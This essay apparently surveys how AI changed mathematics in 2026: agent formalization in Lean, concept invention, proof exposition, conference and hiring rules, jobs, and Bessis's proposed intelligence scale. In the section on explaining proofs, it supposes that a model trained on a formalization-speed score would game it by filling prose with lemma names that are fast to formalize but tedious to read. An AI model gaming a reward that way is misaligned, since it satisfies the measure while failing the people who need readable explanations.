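A commenter on Bessis's essay described this as a whole mathematical community built out of agents. The agents worked as translators, because the textbook supplied the theory. Even so, they had some of their worst trouble with definitions. Three chapters use lists of whole numbers that never increase, such as (4, 2, 1), and agents defined these lists separately for each chapter. When they noticed, they wrote a fourth definition for the chapters to share. The agents switched two chapters to it. The third chapter had about 8,000 lines of code tied to its own definition, so they kept that definition and proved that it was equivalent to the shared one.

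An operation called the Bender–Knuth involution was much harder, and the textbook takes five pages to define it. The operation changes tables of numbers in which the numbers never decrease along a row and always increase down a column. It can, for instance, swap the number of 1s with the number of 2s, but it must not change any 1 that has a 2 directly below it. Take a table with 1, 1 in the top row and a 2 under the first 1. The operation changes only the second 1, which gives 1, 2 in the top row and a 2 below. Changing every 1 to a 2 and every 2 to a 1 would put a 2 above a 1, so the column would no longer increase.

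The agents wrote two definitions of this operation, and both were wrong. One ignored the matched pairs, and the other changed entries at the wrong end of a row. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for a wrong definition. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but could not work out how to fix the definition. The researchers interrupted the run a few times to order detailed reports on what was blocking the remaining targets.

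This is good evidence for what Bessis said about spring 2026. It also suggests why definitions are harder for AI than proofs. Lean rejects an agent's bad proof at once but accepts a bad definition, and the problem appears later in somebody else's lemma.

By November, agents were doing some of the tidying that Bessis thought they could barely do. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes research papers in batches, then groups recurring definitions that have the same mathematical content. It merges approved ones into a shared definition and rebuilds the affected papers on it. In one proposed merger, two papers from the early 2000s each define an "ε-enlargement", which loosens a condition by an amount ε. The shared definition does not require ε to be nonnegative, and only the lemmas that need this assumption state it. People who canonize formal mathematics make many decisions like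 this. But both papers already contained the concept, so the agents only had to recognise it and find a convenient form.

To invent concepts, an AI system would need a way to tell good ones from bad. *Compression is all you need* (2026) offers a possible standard. It argues that human mathematics differs from the rest of all possible formal deductions in that definitions, lemmas and theorems can compress it. A machine could try definitions and keep those that shorten a library the most. Another commenter on the essay recommended the paper as something closer to automatic canonization.

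Length is an imperfect guide to the quality of a definition, though. McCune's single equation for groups is very short, and a library would need only one copy of the thirty or so lines that derive the usual rules from it. Judged by length, it looks like an excellent definition, but Venkatesh could never use it in a course.

Machines and mathematicians may also find different concepts useful. Venkatesh compares his solution of an Olympiad problem with the one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. The only solution is a = b = 1. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by a prime number, as number theorists usually do, because such remainders can be added, multiplied and divided much like ordinary numbers. AlphaProof went straight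 to remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime. If a = 2 and b = 3, for example, ab + 1 is 7. Then 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2 are both divisible by 7 when n is 5, 11, 17 and so on, but not when n is 6, 12, 18 and so on, so their greatest common divisor keeps changing.

A number theorist can easily translate between these two solutions. Venkatesh argues that working with primes saves humans mental effort, and that there is no particular reason for a machine to use them. He thinks machines could change mathematical language so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would struggle to understand one another. An AI system might then become very good at building theories that suit other AI systems.

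### Could a language model ever invent a concept?

Some researchers think language models are the wrong kind of machine for building theories. The best-known case for this view is *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It distinguishes three kinds of inference. Someone who knows that rain makes the street wet, and that it rained, can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who sees wet streets on many rainy days can infer the rule by induction. Someone who sees a wet street and guesses that it rained is using abduction, which means proposing an explanation. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new axioms.

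Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from, because Newton's theory was extremely accurate. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Einstein started instead from a thought experiment about how falling feels. Someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall exactly as they do on Earth, so Einstein proposed that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if somebody gave it Einstein's principles. He thinks it would need a simulated world where it could run its own experiments to reach those principles itself.

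Zahavy's argument rests on one historical case, and his paper contains no experiment. It shows that Einstein did not find his theory by reducing prediction errors, but not that a model trained on many thought experiments and then rewarded for solving problems could never produce one. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He suggests that in mathematics, goals such as generality or minimality might take the place of sense experience, and a machine can pursue those goals without bodily sensation.

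*Nothing from Something* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained small language models on arithmetic without the number zero, then gave them problems that required it. The models did not find zero easily, but training them on ordinary language beforehand helped. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the models used GPT-2's 2019 design. The direction of the result is still interesting, because broader training made the models better at using a concept they had never encountered.

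Observers in 2026 mostly agreed that AI was not yet building new theories, but disagreed about how long that would last. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* also found no conceptually new theories or structures from AI, but predicted that they would come "sooner rather than later".

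The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may already be a partial exception. In the spring, one reader of Bessis's essay predicted that an AI system able to prove the hypothesis would undoubtedly introduce the concepts needed to do so. The link Rubinstein found between primes and elliptic curves may support this prediction, though it is hard to say how much of it was Claude's idea. A new connection is also much less than a theory like Galois's, which changed the questions people asked about equations.

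There is less to report about choosing problems. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) complain that most tests measure only whether a model can reach a correct answer. They treat new concepts that open up whole fields as the highest form of creativity, but it would be very hard to design a test that quickly identifies such concepts. For example, a committee looking at Kolmogorov's entropy in 1958 could not have known that mathematicians would still be using it to settle questions half a century later.

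### Explaining proofs

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao divided the life of a result into stages. According to Gangloff's summary, Tao considered AI already strong at producing proofs and improving fast at checking them, but thought that exposition, publication and making results canonical still needed people. Reviewers in October's First Proof test criticised the exposition of a third of the best system's answers, which fits Tao's description.

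It is fairer to compare AI's mathematics with ordinary human mathematics than with a good textbook, and ordinary human mathematics isn't always well explained either. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called Alpöge's own four-page account of the Riemann proof messy, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. A mathematician who commented on Bessis's essay reported that GPT-5.4 had solved three questions he had posted on MathOverflow years earlier and helped him with a fourth. He had to sift through a lot of plausible nonsense and fill in details, but he learned something new from each proof and thought them no worse than those in a typical useful paper. He pointed out that mathematicians don't usually explain what led them to a proof, and often can't.

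AI proves theorems better than it explains them, perhaps partly because of how people train it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A program can check millions of attempted proofs during training, but nobody can check that many explanations because each needs a patient reader.

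The same commenter suggested replacing that reader with a machine. A model would write two versions of each proof, one in Lean and one in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean would check the formal version. Then a different and possibly weaker model would try to formalize the prose, and the score would be 1 divided by the product of the time taken and the length of the prose.

Suppose the weaker model needs 10 minutes to formalize a two-page proof, giving a score of 1/(10 × 2), or 0.05. Cutting the proof to one page by leaving out steps might raise the time to 40 minutes, which would lower the score to 0.025. Padding it to eight pages might reduce the time to 5 minutes, but the score would again be 0.025. The measure therefore rewards complete but concise prose. It would penalize gaps, undefined symbols and mistakes, which helped make the AI proofs of February so hard to check. It also takes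 little enough compute to use in training.

The commenter conceded that a proof could score well on this measure without being conceptual or inspiring. For example, the highest-scoring proof that the numbers from 1 to 100 sum to 5,050 is probably "add them up", since that takes three words and Lean can do the addition with one command. The pairing argument takes longer to write and formalize, but it is more useful for the next problem. A better test of explanation might be whether the weaker model, after reading the proof, can prove a related theorem that it could not prove before.

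The score also depends on the prose and the Lean code being about the same theorem. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) stresses that Lean cannot check this. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), an agent first formalized a rule of logic without two conditions that the textbook attaches to it, and Lean accepted the faulty rule as a definition. The rule says that a statement proved about an arbitrary y holds for everything, as long as nothing special has been assumed about y. Without that condition, one could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even.

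A model trained on a score learns to raise the score. Tao warned the congress about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. For example, prose full of the names of Mathlib lemmas would be very quick for another model to formalize but tedious for a person to read. People would still have to read a sample of the proofs and say whether they had understood anything.

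### Gyms, blenders and chess

None of this rules out machines that explain, define and build theories better than people. Bessis says people will keep doing mathematics even if that happens. He points out that people still go to the gym although robots are stronger, and that we don't live on liquids although blenders have been better than us at chewing for a century.

The comparison with the gym works well for learning mathematics. Owning a file that contains a proof doesn't make anyone understand it, just as watching a forklift truck doesn't make anyone fit. Bessis thinks the world makes much more sense to someone who has an intuitive grasp of statistics or calculus. That is a reason for societies to teach mathematics, as they teach sport in schools. But people who exercise get most of the benefit themselves, and they usually pay for their own gym membership. Mental exercise also doesn't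 require new mathematics, because there is already far more than anyone could learn in a lifetime. Its benefits therefore don't show that anyone must be paid to discover more.

The comparison with blenders supports an even more limited point. People chew because they enjoy food, and the enjoyment doesn't depend on being good at chewing. Many people will no doubt go on doing mathematics for similar reasons. Nestor Guillen compared the idea that they might stop to saying that people will give up dancing or writing poetry. Hannah Fry, quoted in The Week, fears that pure mathematics could become something that exists "for the recreational joy of it". Guillen and Fry could both be right, since an activity can survive as a pastime after it stops being a profession.

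Chess comes closest to showing that people can earn a living at something machines do better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and *Math after AI* describes the game as "actually thriving". But professional players have an audience that wants to see one person beat another, even if a machine could beat them both. Few people would watch a mathematician work, and an engineer who needs a theorem doesn't care who proved it. Mathematical contests like the old Italian equation-solving duels could perhaps find an audience again, but they would support only a few competitors rather than a whole research community.

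Bessis rejects the comparison with chess. He calls it shortsighted to expect mathematics to become a sport for a few eccentrics, because mathematics helps people make sense of the world in a way that chess doesn't. This is a good reply, but it relies on mathematical understanding being useful, and neither the gym nor the blender shows that this understanding has to come from human researchers.

A reader of the essay objected that Bessis had also given up too much. The reader argued that people do mathematics partly out of a thirst for discovery, and that if AI discovers everything and then explains it, mathematicians will become permanent students. Bessis's own experience is a partial answer. He still regards the moment he discovered that his divided Garside categories were already known, in another form, as the high point of his career. He was struck by the "sudden flash of meaning" and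 doesn't much care whether the idea was original. But he had built the construction himself before he recognised it in someone else's work. A student who gets a finished theory from a machine might understand it perfectly and never have that experience.

Barak makes a better case for keeping human researchers. People often find uses for pure research decades later, in places nobody expected. In 1940 Hardy was confident that nobody would find a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity for many years, but people have since used number theory for cryptography and relativity for satellite navigation. If societies replaced human researchers with machines, they could not find out for a long time whether they had lost something important. Barak also argues that people need an educated society to stay in control of powerful AI. He thinks they can keep up with AI's discoveries, because good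 abstractions have already made it possible to teach quantum mechanics to undergraduates.

This argument for caution gives societies a reason to pay for some human research even if machines seem to do it better, but it doesn't establish how much. Venkatesh is blunter about the profession's future. He thinks mathematics is a tool people use to think, alone and together, and will survive only as long as the wider culture finds it useful.

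## Whether a theorem still earns credit, a post and money

Bessis warns that mathematicians could be "demonetized", a term from monetary policy. A government demonetizes a banknote by declaring that it is no longer money. People who saved in that note become poorer overnight, although the shops are as full as before. Mathematicians who have spent years proving theorems could likewise lose the rewards they expected, although they understand as much as before.

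The warning combines three losses that could happen separately. Committees could become unable to judge mathematicians by their theorems, universities and funders could cut posts and grants, and the public could stop seeing any reason to support mathematics. For example, a committee may still have a post to fill even if it can no longer tell the candidates apart. A government may also close a department whose members everyone considers brilliant.

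### Theorems as evidence of merit

The clearest evidence that theorems are losing value as a signal comes from theoretical computer science, a neighbouring field whose researchers also build careers on proofs. They publish largely through conferences, and a leading one, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its 99-member program committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, its field or the reasons for studying it.

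STOC now limits each author to five submissions. Authors must be human, their names are visible to the reviewers, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Authors must send a video, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, in which at least one of them explains the work. They may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but the instructions allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits, which would go strongly against Bessis's honor code.

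The 2025 and 2026 conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The committee considered 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable guess for 2027, but STOC's public list shows 1,665. Watching each video once would take between 555 and about 830 hours, or six to eight hours per committee member.

The committee's reasoning agrees with the signal argument that proving a hard theorem stops identifying people with new ideas once many others can do it. Reviewers used to infer from a proof that its author understood the problem, but now they want direct evidence of that understanding.

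The number of submissions is weaker evidence than the reasoning. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50 and 66 per cent in a year. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference where many papers report experiments instead of theorems, rose from 20,000 to 60,000, according to the STOC committee. ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, and newcomers to one. AI is evidently helping people write papers of every kind, so some of STOC's extra submissions may come from researchers with good ideas who now write them up faster. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February. A count of authors who could not explain their own papers, if the committee reports one, would be more informative than the number of submissions.

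Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, traces part of the problem to habits older than AI. Students and young professors were already publishing more and more papers that were just good enough for a conference, because departments counted them. He quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." This habit must have increased submissions over the years, but it can't easily explain why STOC's submissions doubled in one year after staying at about 800 for two years.

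Fortnow also quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty on how departments should hire. They ask committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand these works, for example by having them give a blackboard talk.

Limiting the number of papers is an old idea. Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions already ask applicants for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders judge people by a small selection of their work. They do this because counting papers is a bad way to judge research, whether people or AI wrote them. So the American proposal could be a long-overdue reform that circumstances now favor.

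But that explanation doesn't account for the date, because someone who merely disliked counting papers would limit the older ones too. Admitting any number of papers from before July 2026 makes sense if they still show what a candidate can do and newer ones may not. The cutoff is therefore better evidence for the signal argument than the 1,665 submissions are, though it is evidence of what some experienced judges believe, not of how far the signal has weakened.

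Neither a video nor a blackboard talk shows where an idea came from. A candidate could study a machine's proof for a month and explain it beautifully. Thurston might have been content with that, since the candidate would understand the proof and could pass it on, but a department hiring someone to come up with new ideas would learn less than it wanted. Fortnow asks whether committees will reward skilful prompting and access to the more expensive models. He doesn't expect much help from authors' statements about how they used AI, because people will word them carefully once careers depend on them. Recommendation letters are also getting less useful, now that AI seems to write many of them.

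Mathematicians face the same problem in their journals. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says a consensus is emerging on the editorial boards he belongs to that journals should judge the quality of the mathematics, not how much of it AI contributed. Baker agrees, but notes that this leaves the hard question to hiring, tenure and prize committees, which have long treated a paper in a prestigious journal as a sign of its author's ability. If journals ignore who or what had the ideas, those committees will learn less from a publication about the person they are judging.

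### Posts, doctoral places and grants

It is much harder to show that AI has cost mathematicians their jobs. In a summer 2026 essay for Boston Review, the mathematician Michael Harris put the number of mathematics PhDs lost in the United States that year at 200 and attributed the loss to cuts in graduate programs. He was writing before the Navier–Stokes announcement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so those results can't have caused the loss.

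American universities were cutting posts in history and economics, where nobody had built a theorem-proving machine. The American Historical Association counted 425 advertised positions in 2024–25, 16 per cent fewer than the year before. In economics, Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025) reports a 33 per cent fall in full-time US academic positions. Mathematics departments draw on the same university budgets, so a fall of this size in mathematics would not by itself indicate demonetization.

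A comparison between subjects would be more useful. Suppose advertisements for mathematics posts fell by 30 per cent in a year when those for history and economics fell by 20. The extra ten points would be a first estimate of the decline specific to mathematics, and AI might account for only part of it. The comparison would also miss any harm AI did to all three subjects, for instance by making degrees look less worthwhile.

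Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the causes of reduced hiring in theoretical computer science. Wealthy universities and the main state universities are hiring, while many others have cut back or frozen positions. The post attributes this to visa policy, a shortage of federal research money, a falling number of young people and the public's opinion of universities, as well as AI. It also mentions Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services like teaching to become more expensive relative to manufactured goods because a teacher's output hardly rises. Falling enrollment in computer science is another cause, but it is weak evidence about enrollment in mathematics because the job market for programmers has its own troubles.

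Mathematics departments were still hiring in late 2026. On 30 October, seven weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Boston University advertised an assistant professorship in dynamical systems and partial differential equations, the field that includes the Navier–Stokes problem. The post, listed in the National Association of Mathematicians' *job announcements* (2026), pays $120,000 to $140,000 a year and starts in July 2027. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Job Openings* include a three-year research post, funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), from August 2027. Two advertisements don't establish a trend, and the universities may have planned both posts long before the autumn. But a dean who thought AI had made these mathematicians unnecessary could presumably have withdrawn the posts.

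For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), three mathematics students at MIT surveyed 268 doctoral students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. They asked respondents how their chances of staying in mathematics had changed since mid-July. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, about 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay, and 9 per cent said more likely.

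Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* gives more of the results. About 76 per cent thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job, which can become permanent. Sixty-nine per cent feared that research money would move from universities to AI companies. About three quarters had less desire to struggle with hard problems. Some had grown reluctant to share unfinished work in case an AI system completed it first, which is similar to why the Italian equation-solvers hid their methods.

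These answers don't forecast how many people will leave. The students' questionnaire was informal, and anyone worried about AI had more reason to fill it in. "Less likely" can also mean a drop from 90 per cent to 80. Career plans can also change sharply for reasons other than AI. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that, in March 2025, a third of young biomedical researchers who had been planning an academic career no longer expected to have one. In interviews, they cited uncertainty over research funding and government policy.

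The starting date of the mathematics survey helps to separate these causes. By mid-July 2026 the trouble over federal funding was more than a year old, but the largest AI results were still to come, so a change of mind since then is more likely to be about AI. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề vì AI* notes that the survey closed just after OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October. All the answers therefore came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

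The organisers complain that the leading voices on AI have been famous mathematicians, who can speculate "from the safety of a secure job". Professors with tenure have already earned permanent posts with their theorems. A doctoral student who began in 2023 has spent three years on work that may count for much less by the time there is a job to apply for. This could put off the young people departments need, which would do part of the damage Bessis predicts even if no university ever closes a mathematics post because of AI.

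VietNamNet reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a total of 15 million dollars to a fund for mathematicians. Bessis says a few billion dollars would cover the NSF's mathematics budget for decades, so by his estimate 15 million would cover it for a month or two.

### Mathematicians who join AI companies

Peter Woit of Columbia University writes in *End of Civilization News* that AI companies are hiring prominent mathematicians and physicists for very large salaries and a share in the proceeds of going public. On 23 July, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

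They also buy mathematicians' time by the hour. Harris reproduces a January email to his department from a company called Handshake AI, which offered 185 to 400 dollars an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train an AI model to read and summarise research. A professor who accepted could earn up to 4,000 dollars a week on top of a salary. Harris calls this alienated labour, because the firm that commissions the work owns the results and the professor may never learn which firm it is.

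So mathematicians' skills still have value, even if theorems are losing value as credentials. But the job market may not stay this good. Much of the work is improving systems that could later do it themselves, and Bessis thinks the laboratories "can only absorb so many" people. He considers the current hiring an anomaly that keeps the most promising young researchers away from mathematics, though he admits that he would probably go too in their place.

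Despair alone does not explain the moves. Tsimerman is pessimistic about the profession, but he said he was using the publicity from his medal to direct people towards AI safety. Understanding AI's reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the congress where Tsimerman received the medal, and many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. They had found AI helpful in limited ways and seemed to expect it to keep complementing human talent. But the congress was in July, and the students' survey suggests that the mood was worse by October.

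### Paid to teach

The most practical objection to Bessis's forecast is that universities don't employ most mathematicians for their theorems. Baker writes that universities employ so many mathematicians mainly because so many undergraduates take mathematics classes. The mathematics professor who doubted the honor code said much the same in a comment on the essay. He thought researchers at elite universities had more to fear than someone like him, who had always seen teaching as central to his calling.

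A hypothetical department with 3,000 students in classes of 100 has 30 classes to teach. If each member of staff teaches two, it needs 15 people. The department may use theorems to choose between candidates. If theorems became useless for that, it would choose in some other way and still hire 15, because the number of posts depends on the number of students.

This protects teaching more than it protects research. The same department could save money by hiring 15 lecturers with no time for research. Baker argues that people who devote their lives to studying mathematics are best suited to teach it, but a university short of money might hire less suitable teachers. He expects good teaching and exposition to count for more than before, and doubts that research ability alone will be enough to make a career.

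Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, thinks mathematicians can't count on teaching either. Litt's essay on AI and mathematics left him wondering how long research mathematics would last as a profession "outside of the most elite institutions". In remarks that Bessis quotes, he says that fewer students now ask him for tutoring or come to office hours, and that students do very well on homework but far worse in exams. He fears that a university degree may soon be worthless because so many students have AI do their work.

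Swaminathan may be seeing both groups of students that Kontorovich described. Those who learn from AI no longer need his help, and those who copy from it do badly in exams. The mathematician whose MathOverflow questions GPT-5.4 had solved also thought it was a patient explainer, competent enough to replace an undergraduate lecturer. Universities can deal with copying by using more supervised exams, but they have no such remedy for a machine that teaches well. In the invented department, doubling class sizes would reduce the staff from 15 to eight.

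The professor was less alarmed. He replied that students have always found ways to cheat, and that demand for college has fallen mostly because there are fewer young people. The prospective students he talks to still like the idea of going. Bessis answered that he was reporting a fear and that he, too, thought the universities' troubles were more complicated and predated AI.

Bessis connects Swaminathan's worry with his own argument. A student who copies an answer and a profession that collects unread proofs both mistakenly treat the answer as the thing of value. He also claims that unless mathematicians can explain what understanding does for the mind, there will be "no justification whatsoever" for teaching mathematics, because nearly everyone will have instant access to the solution to any problem they meet. This goes too far, since schools still teach arithmetic half a century after the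 pocket calculator became common, and they have not needed a theory of the brain to defend it. Advanced courses may be harder to defend, because far fewer parents would miss them.

### What the public thinks it is paying for

Bessis says mathematicians sold "a bogus idea of math to billions of people", that it is about proving theorems. The professor objected that 99 per cent of the planet has never had any idea what mathematicians do. He wrote that most people probably assume mathematicians are paid to teach, and that mathematicians themselves in practice allocate much of the government's research money. If so, news that machines can prove theorems should not disappoint the public much, because the public never knew it was paying for theorems.

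Mathematicians' statements to their funders also fit Bessis's picture less well than their statements to one another. Harris found the word "understand" in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals that his department sent to the NSF in 2026. Thurston's account of the purpose of mathematics is therefore already in the proposals, though few people outside the profession read them. The NSF has also funded the institute for computer-aided reasoning that Avigad directs, whose stated aim is to "empower mathematicians" to use the new technology. At least one major funder has thus treated AI as a reason to support mathematicians rather than drop them. But it made that decision before the machines settled the Riemann hypothesis, and legislators can also ask Hannah Fry's question about how anyone could now justify funding a mathematics department.

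Another reader accused Bessis of defeatism for taking the AI companies' claims at face value. Bessis replied that the reader was underestimating public relations, and that even a belief "unjustified by the fundamentals" can create conditions that are very hard to live with and have many real consequences. This is a sound answer to both critics. Even without understanding mathematics, a school-leaver who hears that AI has solved it may choose another subject, and a dean who hears the same may not replace a retiring professor.

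The worry has reached some schools. At the press conference where Tsimerman announced his move, a high school reporter asked each prizewinner what they would tell students who feared that AI would leave less room for them in mathematics. Tsimerman advised them to keep learning and improving themselves, because nobody knows how the world will turn out. The advice was kind but gave them no particular reason to choose mathematics.

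Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, asks his fellow theoretical computer scientists to work out why society has been paying them, "quite well, actually". He suggests that it may be to create knowledge for its own sake, spread it, teach students a way of thinking, or solve problems for society and industry. AI threatens some of these justifications more than others. If taxpayers want problems solved, a machine that solves them more cheaply is a good reason to employ fewer theorists. If they want people who can think clearly about numbers and proofs, they will still have to pay teachers, but they may reasonably ask how much original research those teachers need to do.

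## What could be rewarded instead of theorems

Bessis sees no miracle solution, but he makes two proposals for limiting the damage. The first is that mathematicians tell the public plainly that their subject is about understanding. The second is that they create a "Mathematical Intelligence Scale" for AI systems, with people judging the upper levels. Both proposals are about how outsiders see mathematics. Bessis says the first could eventually force the profession to rethink how it evaluates people, but he doesn't say how a committee should choose between two candidates.

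### Coming clean

Bessis compares his first proposal to a product recall. He thinks mathematicians' usual passing remarks about understanding sound to the public like an excuse. He wants mathematicians to repeat the message constantly and to start at once, before there is a disaster to explain away.

The largest attempt came on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Scholze, Viazovska and Deligne, published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted by Tao (2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and say that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign" of new insights. This is very close to Bessis's idea of a theorem as a cryptographic proof.

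Bessis had asked for this message, but it came five months later, from people who seemed to be complaining about a defeat. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* presented it as a warning about the AI companies and explained further down what the medallists think mathematics is for.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026), whose work with Noam Elkies prepared the way for Viazovska's proof, gives the public a more practical reason to care. He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Suppose a hospital manager asks a machine for the average waiting time and learns that it is 40 minutes. That average would be correct even if nine in ten patients waited ten minutes and the rest waited just over five hours. The manager would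 need to understand averages to know to ask a different question. Voters and deans can follow this argument more easily than one about neuroplasticity, but it supports teaching statistics better than it supports research on prime numbers.

*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with Tim Gowers's attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes, not knowing that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have successive differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found by experiment that repeating the process with fourth powers ends at 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and that higher powers follow the same pattern. He proved nothing about Fermat's equation but learned a lot.

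Mathematicians who come clean have a problem, because people can check whether they mean it. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the AI companies but says the mathematical community's own goals don't seem aligned with understanding either. If they were, he argues, it would have taken much better care of its students and ideas. He also finds it ironic that the medallists criticised rushed announcements in a statement they were in too much of a hurry to consult anyone about.

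M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, makes the criticism more specific in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), pointing out that departments count papers and journals compete for results. It would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan thinks the medallists wasted a great chance to push for different rewards. More than 7,200 people had signed their statement by 16 September, surely including many who sit on hiring committees.

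This is a fair objection to Bessis's first proposal as well. A student who is told that mathematics is about understanding can look up who got the last three posts in the department. If all three went to the people with the hardest theorems, the student has good reason to give those decisions more weight than what the department says.

The other response in Proofs and Prompts comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects the medallists' objections to look less convincing with time. He points out that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem with large rewards, and nobody now regrets that satellites do it. But sailors only wanted to know where they were, so a device that gave their position was enough. In Bessis's terms, longitude was applied mathematics. Nguyen's better argument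 is that if the famous problems of pure mathematics turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is also a discovery, because it shows that people were wrong about what takes human ingenuity.

### A scale with human judges

Bessis's second proposal is a scale like the one for self-driving cars. He suggests calling it the Mathematical Intelligence Scale or the Mathematical Automation Scale, as if the names were interchangeable, but measuring intelligence is different from measuring automation.

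The scale for cars runs from 0 to 5 and describes who does the driving. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. At level 5, it never needs a driver. Assigning a level doesn't require judging how well the car drives. An automation scale for mathematics would similarly record who chose the problem, who had the main idea and who wrote the explanation. An intelligence scale would also require judging how good the mathematics is. Bessis seems to want an intelligence scale, since he complains that existing benchmarks don't measure intelligibility and concept-building.

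He describes only one point on the scale. When AI crushes the next First Proof test, he writes, the press release should say that it has reached "level 3 (out of 10)". Starting from there, three of the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the AI system would have to do | Who would judge | A human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Prove a precise statement that someone else has posed | Referees, or Lean | A lemma from First Proof |
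| 6 | Explain a proof well enough for others to prove something new with it | Specialists who had no part in the work | Viazovska's proof in eight dimensions |
| 9 | Introduce a concept that changes the questions mathematicians ask | Mathematicians from several fields, years later | Galois's use of groups |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reached level 3 on 21 November, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. Every correct answer to First Proof also reached level 3, so the scale puts the most famous conjecture in mathematics on the same level as a five-page lemma. A press release announcing that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and achieved level 3 out of 10 would have made mathematicians look ridiculous. The scale would need a second number for difficulty, which would make results harder to report in a headline.

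Level 6 is harder to decide. Alpöge could not explain the proof when he released it, so it would have failed level 6 that day. Within nine days, Axiom Math had announced its extension of the method, and Michael Rubinstein was explaining the argument with help from AI. The judges would have to decide how much of the explanation to credit to AI, which is the kind of question an automation scale is for. For level 9, mathematicians may not know for a decade whether the link between primes and elliptic curves has changed the questions they ask.

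There is precedent for this kind of judging, since the reviewers of October's First Proof answers marked exposition as well as correctness. But on an intelligence scale, mathematicians would be grading a competitor for their own jobs, and some of the best-qualified judges work for the companies or advise them. Blind grading would help with ordinary results if the judges could not tell a machine's style from a person's, but it would not help with the Riemann hypothesis, because everyone knows who proved it.

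Bessis argues that the scale would not be cheating, because the tests people already use are subjective too. Somebody chose the First Proof questions and the Millennium problems, and only the checking of the answers is objective. He adds that when Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, their contemporaries could tell fairly clearly that something major had happened. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that judgement has no place in mathematics, but it doesn't help much in the middle of the scale, where reasonable judges could disagree about whether an explanation deserves a 5 or a 6.

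Timing would largely determine whether the scale looked like moving the goalposts. If mathematicians had published the levels in April, with examples of human work at each one, nobody could have accused them in November of inventing level 6 to keep Claude out. They would also have to apply the scale to themselves. Bessis thinks that most published research falls well within the Overhang, so most human papers might get a 3 or a 4. If mathematicians told the public not to be impressed by level 3, they would also be telling it that most of them work at that level.

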